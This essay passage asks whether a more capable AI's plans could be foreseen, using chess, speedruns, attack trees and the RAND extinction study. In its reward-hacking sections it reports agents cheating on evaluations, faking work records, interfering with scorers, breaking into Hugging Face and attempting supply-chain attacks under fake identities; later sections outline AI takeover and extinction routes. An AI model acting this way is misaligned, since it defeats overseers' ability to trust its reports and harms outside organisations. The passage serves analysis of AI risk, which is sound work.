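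One reader replied that early engines played ugly moves because they were limited, and won because people couldn't calculate as far ahead. But AlphaZero plays beautiful games, the reader said, and the best play will tend towards elegance. On this view, an AI that took over soon after overtaking us would use unremarkable plans and carry them out almost without error.

Many commentators thought AlphaZero's style was more human than that of older engines, and the Maia tests offer a little support for this. The strong version of Leela matched the moves of players rated above 2000 more often than Stockfish at depth 15 did, but only by about three percentage points.

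Other readers gave speedruns as a counterexample. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible, and the best ones often look insane to an ordinary player, particularly if the runner uses software to control the game frame by frame. A character may walk backwards into a wall for several seconds because a programming error will then throw him to the end of the level. Another reader considered the 262-move checkmate a better guide than AlphaZero. This reader argued that people break problems into parts because they can hold only a few things in mind, and that a system without that limit might produce plans with no parts we would recognise. We would find such plans incomprehensible, though not necessarily stupid.

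These examples differ in how much the player could practise. The tablebase covers every position it is used for. A speedrunner with a perfect copy of the game can try the same trick thousands of times, and one reader observed that exploiting glitches usually depends on this. Early speedruns of a new game mostly look like ordinary play done very well. An AI that could test its plan without limit on an exact copy of its target might therefore choose a very strange one. If it had only one attempt and couldn't rehearse how people would react, it would have more reason to choose a plan that could survive surprises, which we might find easier to follow.

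Whether a plan looks stupid also depends on what the observer knows. In the age of analogue telephones, people could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box, because it produced the tone that the network used as a signal. One reader called the trick clever and the network's design foolish. A telephone engineer who knew about the tone would not have found the use of a whistle odd.

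### What chess leaves out

Chess is easier to practise than most of what an AI might try to do, which limits the analogy. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games. An AI can't learn to take over the world by repeated attempts on that scale. But it could practise breaking into a copy of a common computer program, so chess is a better analogy for hacking than for politics.

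Chess also has rules that neither player can change, and everyone knows that the players want to win. In the Maia tests, the whole board was visible and each prediction was a choice among the legal moves. A person forecasting what an AI will do may not know its goal or what it has already done, and she can't list its options. We should expect her to do worse than the 1100 network did, even if the AI's lead over her were only as large as a master's over an 1100-rated player.

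Both sides in an ordinary chess game start with the same pieces. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that superior intelligence matters much less when the starting positions are unequal. A weak player could easily beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns, and great human players of the strategy game StarCraft might consistently beat one that had to start 30 seconds late. On this view, a lone AI facing all of humanity is like a StarCraft player with one unit against an opponent whose bases already cover the map.

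But people can badly misjudge how large a handicap has to be to outweigh skill. In 2026, the Leela project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 fast games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen for a knight. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns and a knight as three, so Leela started six pawns behind. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organiser then allowed players three minutes each plus one second per move. Players took on Leela in more than 400 games at that speed. Several grandmasters failed before another, Jeffery Xiong, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32.

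Leela often won by reaching blocked positions in which the human couldn't make progress without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which left many chances for mistakes. The organiser, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, was sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with every extra minute of thinking time. The comparison with AI therefore depends on how long a struggle would last, since people would have time to think over years but not over an afternoon.

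A handicap also limits what the stronger player can do. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess reported losing several times to Leela when it played without its queen. When Leela played without both bishops and both knights instead, the reader won within nine games. With so few pieces left, Leela had few possible moves, and near the end of the game the reader could check each one. Removing the pieces made the domain less rich, and operators might do the same to an AI by cutting off its channels to the outside.

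We can't tell from the queen-for-knight games how large a handicap a real AI would have without first deciding what counts as its pieces. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective's essay thought people were likely to hand over most of their decisions to AI systems voluntarily, in which case the AI would begin with much more than one unit.

Kaufman's rules denied the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine. Almost any of the losing players would have won at queen-for-knight odds if they could have consulted Stockfish. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, think this ban is the most important difference between chess and a conflict with AI, since people in a real conflict will use every tool they have. They distinguish AI systems that do short tasks, such as writing code or designing a protein, from systems that pursue plans over years. They imagine people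 with the help of short-task systems competing against a system that plans over years, much like two firms that both employ AI engineers when only one has an AI chief executive.

The argument holds only if people can rely on their tools. A chess player can trust Stockfish because it is designed only to win for whichever side it is playing. More tools might not help if they were copies of the AI that people were trying to resist, or if that AI could tamper with them. This is much less of a problem where people can check the tools' work independently, as with a formal proof that a piece of software is secure.

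Barak and Edelman also doubt that long-range planning would give an AI much of an advantage. Many real systems are chaotic, so beyond some time horizon even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Plans that depend on a long tree of moves and countermoves are therefore much less useful in the real world than in chess. A plan with 20 steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 95% chance, works only 36% of the time.

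This gives the simplest-route forecaster a better argument than Occam's razor did, because a plan with fewer steps that can fail is more likely to work. But the argument applies only to steps the plan can't do without, and an AI could add a backup for a doubtful step, as it did with plan B earlier. The AI could also look for a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable events. A reader of the StarCraft argument gave the example of a plan that works in any weather and so doesn't require a forecast.

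## When trained AI systems take the easy route and when they do not

In chess, checkmate is both the goal and the measure of success. People who train AI systems usually have only an approximate measure of what they want, so a system can score well without doing the job. Much of the evidence about whether real systems take the easiest route comes from such cases.

In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the result its designers intended. They compare it to a student copying someone else's homework. When the objective is a reward, people also call it *reward hacking*. By 2020, DeepMind's list of specification gaming cases had around 60 examples.

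### Why training favours shortcuts

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, a formula scores the results, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. In *digital evolution*, a computer scores a population of programs, keeps copies of the best ones with small random changes, and discards the others. Both methods select for whatever the score measures, which may not be what the designer wanted.

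Suppose a model is learning to repair faulty software. In 1,000 attempts, it produces one real repair and 20 tricks that make the tests pass without fixing anything. All 21 get full marks. If training teaches the model to imitate these 21 attempts, it will learn to use a trick about 95% of the time, because 20 of the 21 are tricks.

The model learns the tricks because it comes across them more often, though they may not take any less work to carry out. A trick with ten thousand steps would earn the same reward as one with ten, unless the designer also penalised the model for each step. A shortcut that the model never tries earns no reward, however little work it would have taken. So training favours routes that are easy to find, which are not always the ones that take the least work or seem obvious to a person.

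The measure used to score a system is often flawed. Good ways of doing the job should score highly, but some bad ways usually will too. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected researchers' first-hand accounts of such cases, and they observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the result the experimenter wanted.

A better training algorithm can make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a measure is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm may miss the loophole and produce something close to what the designer intended, while a very good one may find an intricate solution that is quite different. We should therefore expect some shortcuts to be intricate as algorithms improve.

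### What the designers expected

In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulation with gravity and friction. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped to see clever limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Someone who thought only about the score might have predicted the falling, since Sims had let the creatures grow tall.

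Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. To rule out such towers, he instead measured how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores then improved nearly tenfold, because long thin poles with a large head kicked off, toppled over and swung their feet into the air as they fell.

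The tower was fairly easy to foresee, especially after Sims's experience. The toppling pole was harder, and Krcah missed it even though he had just closed a similar loophole. (Operators who block the cheapest plan on their own list, as in the model of the thousand plans, run the same risk.)

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by digital evolution. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program to fix and tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. A tester who had looked for the shortest output that would pass would probably have thought of this.

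In a 1997 competition at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program, which had learned by digital evolution, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. To foresee this trick, a forecaster would have had to know how the opposing programs stored the board, because studying the rules of the game would not have helped.

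Two of DeepMind's examples look easier to predict. Engineers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. They expected the arm to lift the block, but it turned the block upside down. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers gave a program points for hitting green blocks along the track, to guide it to the finish. The boat went in circles instead, hitting the same blocks over and over.

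A forecaster could have found either shortcut by ignoring the purpose of the task and looking for the easiest way to raise the score. The shortcuts surprised the designers because they had mostly thought about good ways to do the job. Shortcuts can also work when a human judges the result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person evaluating it.

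### Cheating by recent models

In those older cases, the shortcut emerged over many rounds of training on one task. Recent AI *agents*, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools, also look for shortcuts during a single attempt at a task.

METR (2026) had trouble measuring the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the model cheated. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested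 with the same set-up.

Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

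When METR left out the attempts to cheat, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, apparently because every usable run on those tasks had involved an attempt to cheat. Someone who expects AI systems to take the simplest route would predict this, because a shortcut saves more work on a long task than on a short one. But METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate might be different in another test.

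Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, that every model it tested for cheating in hacking exercises had attempted it. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

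By AISI's count, a prediction that a particular run would include an attempt to cheat would therefore have been wrong more than 85% of the time. AISI may have missed some attempts, because the models often didn't mention cheating in their *chain of thought* (the text in which a model works through a problem) and didn't reliably admit to it afterwards. But it is much safer to predict that a model will cheat at some point. If the runs are independent, even a model that cheats in 7.8% of runs has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 50.

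AISI also gave one model a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the task's set-up. CyberScoop, a news site about computer security, reports that the model was unusually persistent in trying to cheat. A model that only minimized effort would have given up, because reporting that a task is impossible takes hardly any effort, so least effort predicts cheating only if the system is also trying to pass.

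### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each task gives an agent a target program and tells it to use one particular weakness to obtain a secret string called a *flag*. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

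Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat that let them produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. A forecaster who knew about this cheat and understood the tests would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop.

But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They wrongly concluded that the *scorer*, the program that graded them, would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate by replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of their work and interfering with the grading.

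About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research judge that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked by looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there. Many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. Someone who knew only that agents had broken into a company that stores datasets would probably have guessed that they were trying to steal the answers.

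As explained earlier, the most an AI will spend rises as its best plan becomes less reliable, which helps to explain why the agents didn't stop. Suppose that passing is worth 100 units to an agent and that submitting the flag costs 1. If the agent thinks the flag has a 95% chance of passing, it will spend at most 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units. If it thinks the chance is 2%, the limit rises to 1 + 0.98 × 100 = 99.

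To use this limit, the forecaster needs the agent's own estimate of the flag's chance of passing, even if that estimate is wrong. Someone who knew exactly how the scorer worked could have predicted very little further effort and been badly mistaken. The agents overlooked an easier plan that the testers could have pointed out, so they were not efficient relative to the testers. This forecasting error differs from the one Vinge's principle describes.

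The agents may also have had little reason to save effort. Some had budgets large enough to run for many days. An agent that gets no credit for unused budget loses nothing by continuing, so we can't use a preference for low-effort plans to predict when it will stop.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Agents that acted as recruiters often looked for volunteers with little budget left, so the group used up the attempts that were worth least to it. A forecaster would have done better to estimate how much of the group's resources a strategy would use, rather than each agent's, but she would first have had to foresee that the agents would act as a group. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other.

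The investigators' account of the motives is plausible but not certain. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read these records. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, and most of the others were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found that Sol made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

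### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests in 2026. It gave agents hacking challenges on a simulated network, with access to the internet, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. In *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, Constellation Research reports 19 instances of attempted attacks.

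AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. This affects what a cost argument would predict, because an agent that believes it is in a fictional scenario has little reason to weigh harm to outsiders or worry about getting caught. By October, AISI was describing the behaviour as an alignment failure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they get from somebody else).

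In September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. It found that Astra, a newer OpenAI model than Sol, carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This doesn't by itself show that Astra was more willing to attack, since a model that is better at hacking may also find more opportunities. But a forecaster who expected a more capable model to need such a roundabout method less would have wrongly predicted fewer attacks.

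Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra created fake identities during simulated attacks in outside tests. Socket sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in such threats, but it attributes the finding to OpenAI's own system card. The finding counts somewhat against the expectation that a clever AI would not bother with a front company and a false name. However, a false name that takes a person some trouble to set up and maintain may take an AI agent very little, and we can't tell from the finding whether Astra had an easier plan that would have worked as well.

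OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be correct, because the models faced different tasks under different conditions. But anyone predicting AISI's results from OpenAI's figures alone would have got the ranking backwards. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to explain that seeing no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

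### Hindsight and selection

People who expected trained systems to take the path of least effort have a mixed record, and it is difficult to score fairly. They were right that the systems would look for shortcuts, but they would usually have been wrong about which ones. They also had no reason, from the idea of least effort alone, to expect that agents with a working cheat would go on to attack another company.

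Lehman and colleagues warn about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The researchers who wrote the sorting tests did not think of the empty list, though it seems obvious now. It is also easy to say, thirty years later, that Sims should have expected his creatures to fall over. A fair test would show forecasters the measure before training began and ask them to write down the shortcuts they expected. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had come as a surprise.

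The choice of cases is a separate problem. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 and published 32 as a collection of "greatest hits". If researchers had run 10,000 experiments and only 1% had ended in a surprising shortcut, they would still have had 100 anecdotes to send in. The collection shows that such shortcuts occur in many kinds of system, but we can't use it to estimate how often they occur or what share of them the designers had expected.

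Incidents make the news for the same reason. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 used the message board. Anthropic had four known incidents in which its models reached the real internet during hacking tests, although they had been told they were in a simulation. It then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. But many of those transcripts may have offered no opportunity for an attack, so four divided by 9.2 million does not measure how often a model attacks when it can.

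AISI's cheating rates are more useful because they include the runs in which it found no cheating. But they come from hacking tests, so we should not expect the same rates when people use these models to write reports or book flights.

Selection can also make cheating look rarer than it is, because researchers can count only the cheating they detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehave much less in such tests, METR says it could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

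## Attack trees, scenarios and feasibility studies

Security engineers have to anticipate attacks, so many of them list every attack they can think of and estimate what each would cost the attacker. People who study what a very capable AI could do often do much the same, listing the routes to some disaster and judging how hard each would be.

### Opening a safe

The security expert Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained how to organise such a list. An *attack tree* is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, called the root, and the ways of reaching it branching out below. His example is opening a safe. Part of the tree looks like this:

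- Open the safe
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it is easy to open later
  - Learn the combination
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Eavesdrop (listen to a conversation AND get the owner to say the combination in it)

Most branches are alternatives, so a burglar needs only one. Schneier calls a point where alternatives meet an *OR node*. Eavesdropping is an *AND node*, because the burglar must do both things in the brackets.

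The engineer estimates the cost of each item at the bottom of the tree, then works upward. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs as much as all its branches together. If listening in cost $25,000 and steering the conversation cost $40,000, eavesdropping, which requires both, would cost $65,000. The cost at the root is that of the cheapest attack, and the engineer can trace it back down the tree to identify that attack.

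In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Suppose the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise, and it now takes $80,000 to bribe him. The price of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the cost of hiring thugs to threaten him. The pay rise added $60,000 to the price of a bribe but only $40,000 to the price of opening the safe, because the burglar can switch to threats. (Schneier made up these figures, and says that a real defender would have to research them.)

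The tree also lets the defender ignore some attacks. If the safe holds $100,000, she need not worry about attacks that cost more than that. This cost argument works if she knows what the contents are worth to the burglar. She also has to know what kind of burglar she faces. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail.

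A standard principle of computer security is that an intruder may use any available means of getting in, including ones the defenders don't expect. Schneier illustrates this with PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, although a spy could much more easily install a program that records what the victim types. Schneier compares lengthening the key to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a low fence all the way round would give better protection.

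A defender who follows this principle doesn't have to predict that an attacker will take the simplest route, because she tries to make every route expensive. The cost of the cheapest attack on her tree is only an upper limit on how secure the safe is.

### Missing branches and wrong costs

Schneier says that his own tree is incomplete and invites readers to think of more attacks. Suppose the owner never changed the factory combination, which anyone can look up. The tree would still put the price of opening the safe at $20,000. When an engineer forgets an alternative, the target can only look safer than it is. (Forgetting a necessary step has the opposite effect, because the attack then looks cheaper than it is.)

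To find attacks missing from a tree, Schneier suggests giving it to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits there is always a chance that an attack has been forgotten. The method works best when the defenders together know about as much as the attacker. If an AI's plan relies on facts that no human knows, more reviewers could add many branches and still miss that plan.

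An engineer can make sure that an attack tree has no missing branches by dividing the possibilities so that they cover everything. For example, a burglar either gets help from someone or works alone. But "works alone" then includes methods that nobody has thought of, and the engineer can't estimate the cost of the cheapest one.

A tree can also include the right attack but give the wrong cost for it. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, estimates costs for an attacker who has to hire people for each task. The author warns that the costs could be very different for a skilled hacker, and that time might then be a better measure than money. As with the front company, the costs could be different again for an AI.

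The difficulty of an attack can also change. In Schneier's PGP tree, breaking the RSA encryption was so much harder than the alternatives that he thought the choice between a 1,024-bit and a 2,048-bit key didn't really matter. In early December 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It was not yet clear what had happened, but breaking RSA may have become much easier. A program that records typing could still be the easiest way to read one person's mail, but a spy who wanted to read a million people's mail might now prefer to attack the encryption.

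### Plans as lower bounds

As explained earlier, the lowest-cost plan a forecaster can find sets an upper limit on an AI's costs. A *lower-bound argument* similarly uses a plan to set a minimum on what an AI could achieve, without predicting that the AI would use that plan.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky presents a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid doing so. In this model, the AI gets people to unknowingly help it build microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. He uses nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis has shown that such machines are physically possible. He concludes that losing a conflict with such an AI would be *at least* that deadly.

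The same essay uses an example plan to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to stop people from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever builds a safe AI will need to use it for this purpose, and his example is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this plan and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, so an AI that could destroy the chips could also carry out a somewhat easier plan that achieved the same result.

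Both arguments depend on the plan being possible. Critics often object that each lower-bound argument assumes an ability nobody has demonstrated. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. He says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

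AlphaFold 2 resolved that particular doubt. It doesn't show that anyone could build the machines in Yudkowsky's example, which is a much larger problem. He also picked this case because the critics turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell from it how often such critics are right.

Another reply is that the argument doesn't depend on any single ability. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, calls the hypothesis that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Someone who doubts the nanotechnology would still have to consider the other advantages. But these may all depend on one assumption, such as that an AI could learn what it needs without years of slow experiments. A good objection to that assumption would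 then count against all of them.

*The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers will remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its main work and leave the others, so the AI will probably be bad at things it was never meant to do, such as conquering the planet. Bobby Fischer's wild conspiracy theories, for instance, were a flaw that did not hurt his chess. One reply is that developers may train AI systems in many of the skills that conquest would take, including strategic planning, getting people to do things and controlling physical systems.

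In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sketched how an AI might take over, then told readers not to fix on the details, because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise presents its one long extinction story, about a fictional AI called Sable, as an illustration of how things might go. Details make a danger easier to imagine, but they also put some readers off. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* gives the many "sci-fi" elements in such scenarios as a common reason people don't take AI risk seriously.

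Readers can ignore the details of a plan that is only an illustration. Bostrom's sketch, for example, could still illustrate the idea of a takeover even if one of its steps were impossible. But a plan meant to prove a lower bound has to work. If one of its steps is impossible, the proof fails, though other plans might prove the same bound.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of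 society as success.

They examined three routes. The table combines Vermeer's account with the report extracts quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | What the AI would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A role in launch decisions, a way to deceive the people who make them, or unauthorised control of the weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
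| Pandemic | People or capable robots to do the physical work, and a way to reach isolated survivors | Impossible to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Industrial production of very strong greenhouse gases, hidden from monitors | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help to cause it |

Vermeer's team judged that humans are too numerous and too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads to kill them all, though the warheads would kill a vast number of people. The size of the population also makes extinction by disease difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

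The team also found four things that an AI would need on any route: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. These would form an AND node in an attack tree. Vermeer concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, but he didn't rule it out. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, but supports research on AI safety, better monitoring for pandemics, and cuts in nuclear weapons and heat-trapping chemicals.

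A single convincing scenario would have disproved the team's hypothesis, but confirming it required showing that no such scenario exists, which they couldn't do by examining three. The report calls one of the three, the heating of the planet, "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The study is therefore less reassuring than the statement that extinction would be very hard to cause.

The finding about nuclear weapons is the most secure because it depends on the number of warheads and the size of the planet. A smarter AI would have no more warheads to launch unless it built some. But the finding applies only to nuclear war on its own. The report says that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and a method that would leave many survivors by itself could then be enough to kill those who had survived another.

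In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory saw no reason why a future AI should keep to the study's three routes, and thought that RAND had in effect tried to predict what something far smarter than its researchers would do. It also argued that an AI would probably take control first. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control of humanity in a similar way could kill everyone by any method and take as long as it liked.

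Taking control first would remove some of the difficulties on RAND's list, since an AI that already ruled us would have much less need to hide what it was doing. But taking control is an extra step that RAND didn't analyse, and it might be the hardest one. The Dutch surrendered to a country that had already invaded them with an army, and the comparison doesn't show how an AI would get the equivalent of an army.

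A reader of the reply complained that it gave no example of a strategy RAND had missed, and said that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. Asking for an example is reasonable, since a good one would settle whether RAND had missed anything. But as we saw in the model of the thousand plans, failing to think of another plan is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Ten steps or twenty routes

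People who doubt a scenario often count its steps. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all succeed is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

People who think that disaster is likely count routes instead. If there are twenty independent routes to disaster and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

These calculations are consistent. If there were twenty independent routes to disaster, each with ten steps that each had an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance of disaster would be about 90%. Someone who read a detailed account of any one route would still be right to think that route improbable.

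Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. An AI that has managed nine difficult steps is probably very capable, so its chance at the tenth should be higher than 80%. In the extreme case, there is an 80% chance that the AI can do all ten steps and a 20% chance that it can do none of them. The whole plan then has an 80% chance of success, the same as each step alone.

Dependence between routes usually has the opposite effect. All of RAND's routes require the AI to deceive people and to survive without them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI meets requirements like these, and that each of the twenty routes then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 10%. If we know only that each of the twenty routes has a 5% chance, the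 chance of disaster could be anywhere from 5%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if exactly one always succeeds.

Defenders benefit when different routes share a requirement. If every route depends on deceiving people, better ways to detect deception make all of them harder, including routes that nobody has listed. A scenario can reveal such a requirement even if its events never happen. In *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), RAND used scenario exercises to suggest what the US government would need in order to prepare for advanced AI, such as early warning of disease outbreaks and better counterintelligence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, and describes them as possibilities we can work to avoid.

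### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 onwards, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues described it as "one of many possible futures" but said they aimed for predictive accuracy. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence), although their median estimates were somewhat later.

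The arithmetic of the ten steps suggests that nobody should expect such a long story to come true in every detail. But its authors attached dates and numbers to many of the details, so they could check those one by one. They did so for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Here are some of the results:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
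| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the measurable quantities were improving at an estimated 65% of the predicted pace. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, doesn't count for too much. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

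They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these are harder to grade, and they were grading their own work. For example, they had predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and counted this as correct because new versions were coming out more often. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining, and would have given the prediction a B or B-minus.

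More recent evidence about the pace is conflicting. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration coming from AI. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI was already speeding up its own development as much as the scenario expected it to five months later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite view from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that from June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario projected. Both could be right, since they measure different things at different companies.

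Most of these grades are for the speed of progress, the size of companies and the amount of computing power. A forecaster could get all of them right without knowing how a superintelligence would try to outwit its developers. The grades don't cover the parts of the story in which AI systems work against their developers, because those parts are set after 2025.

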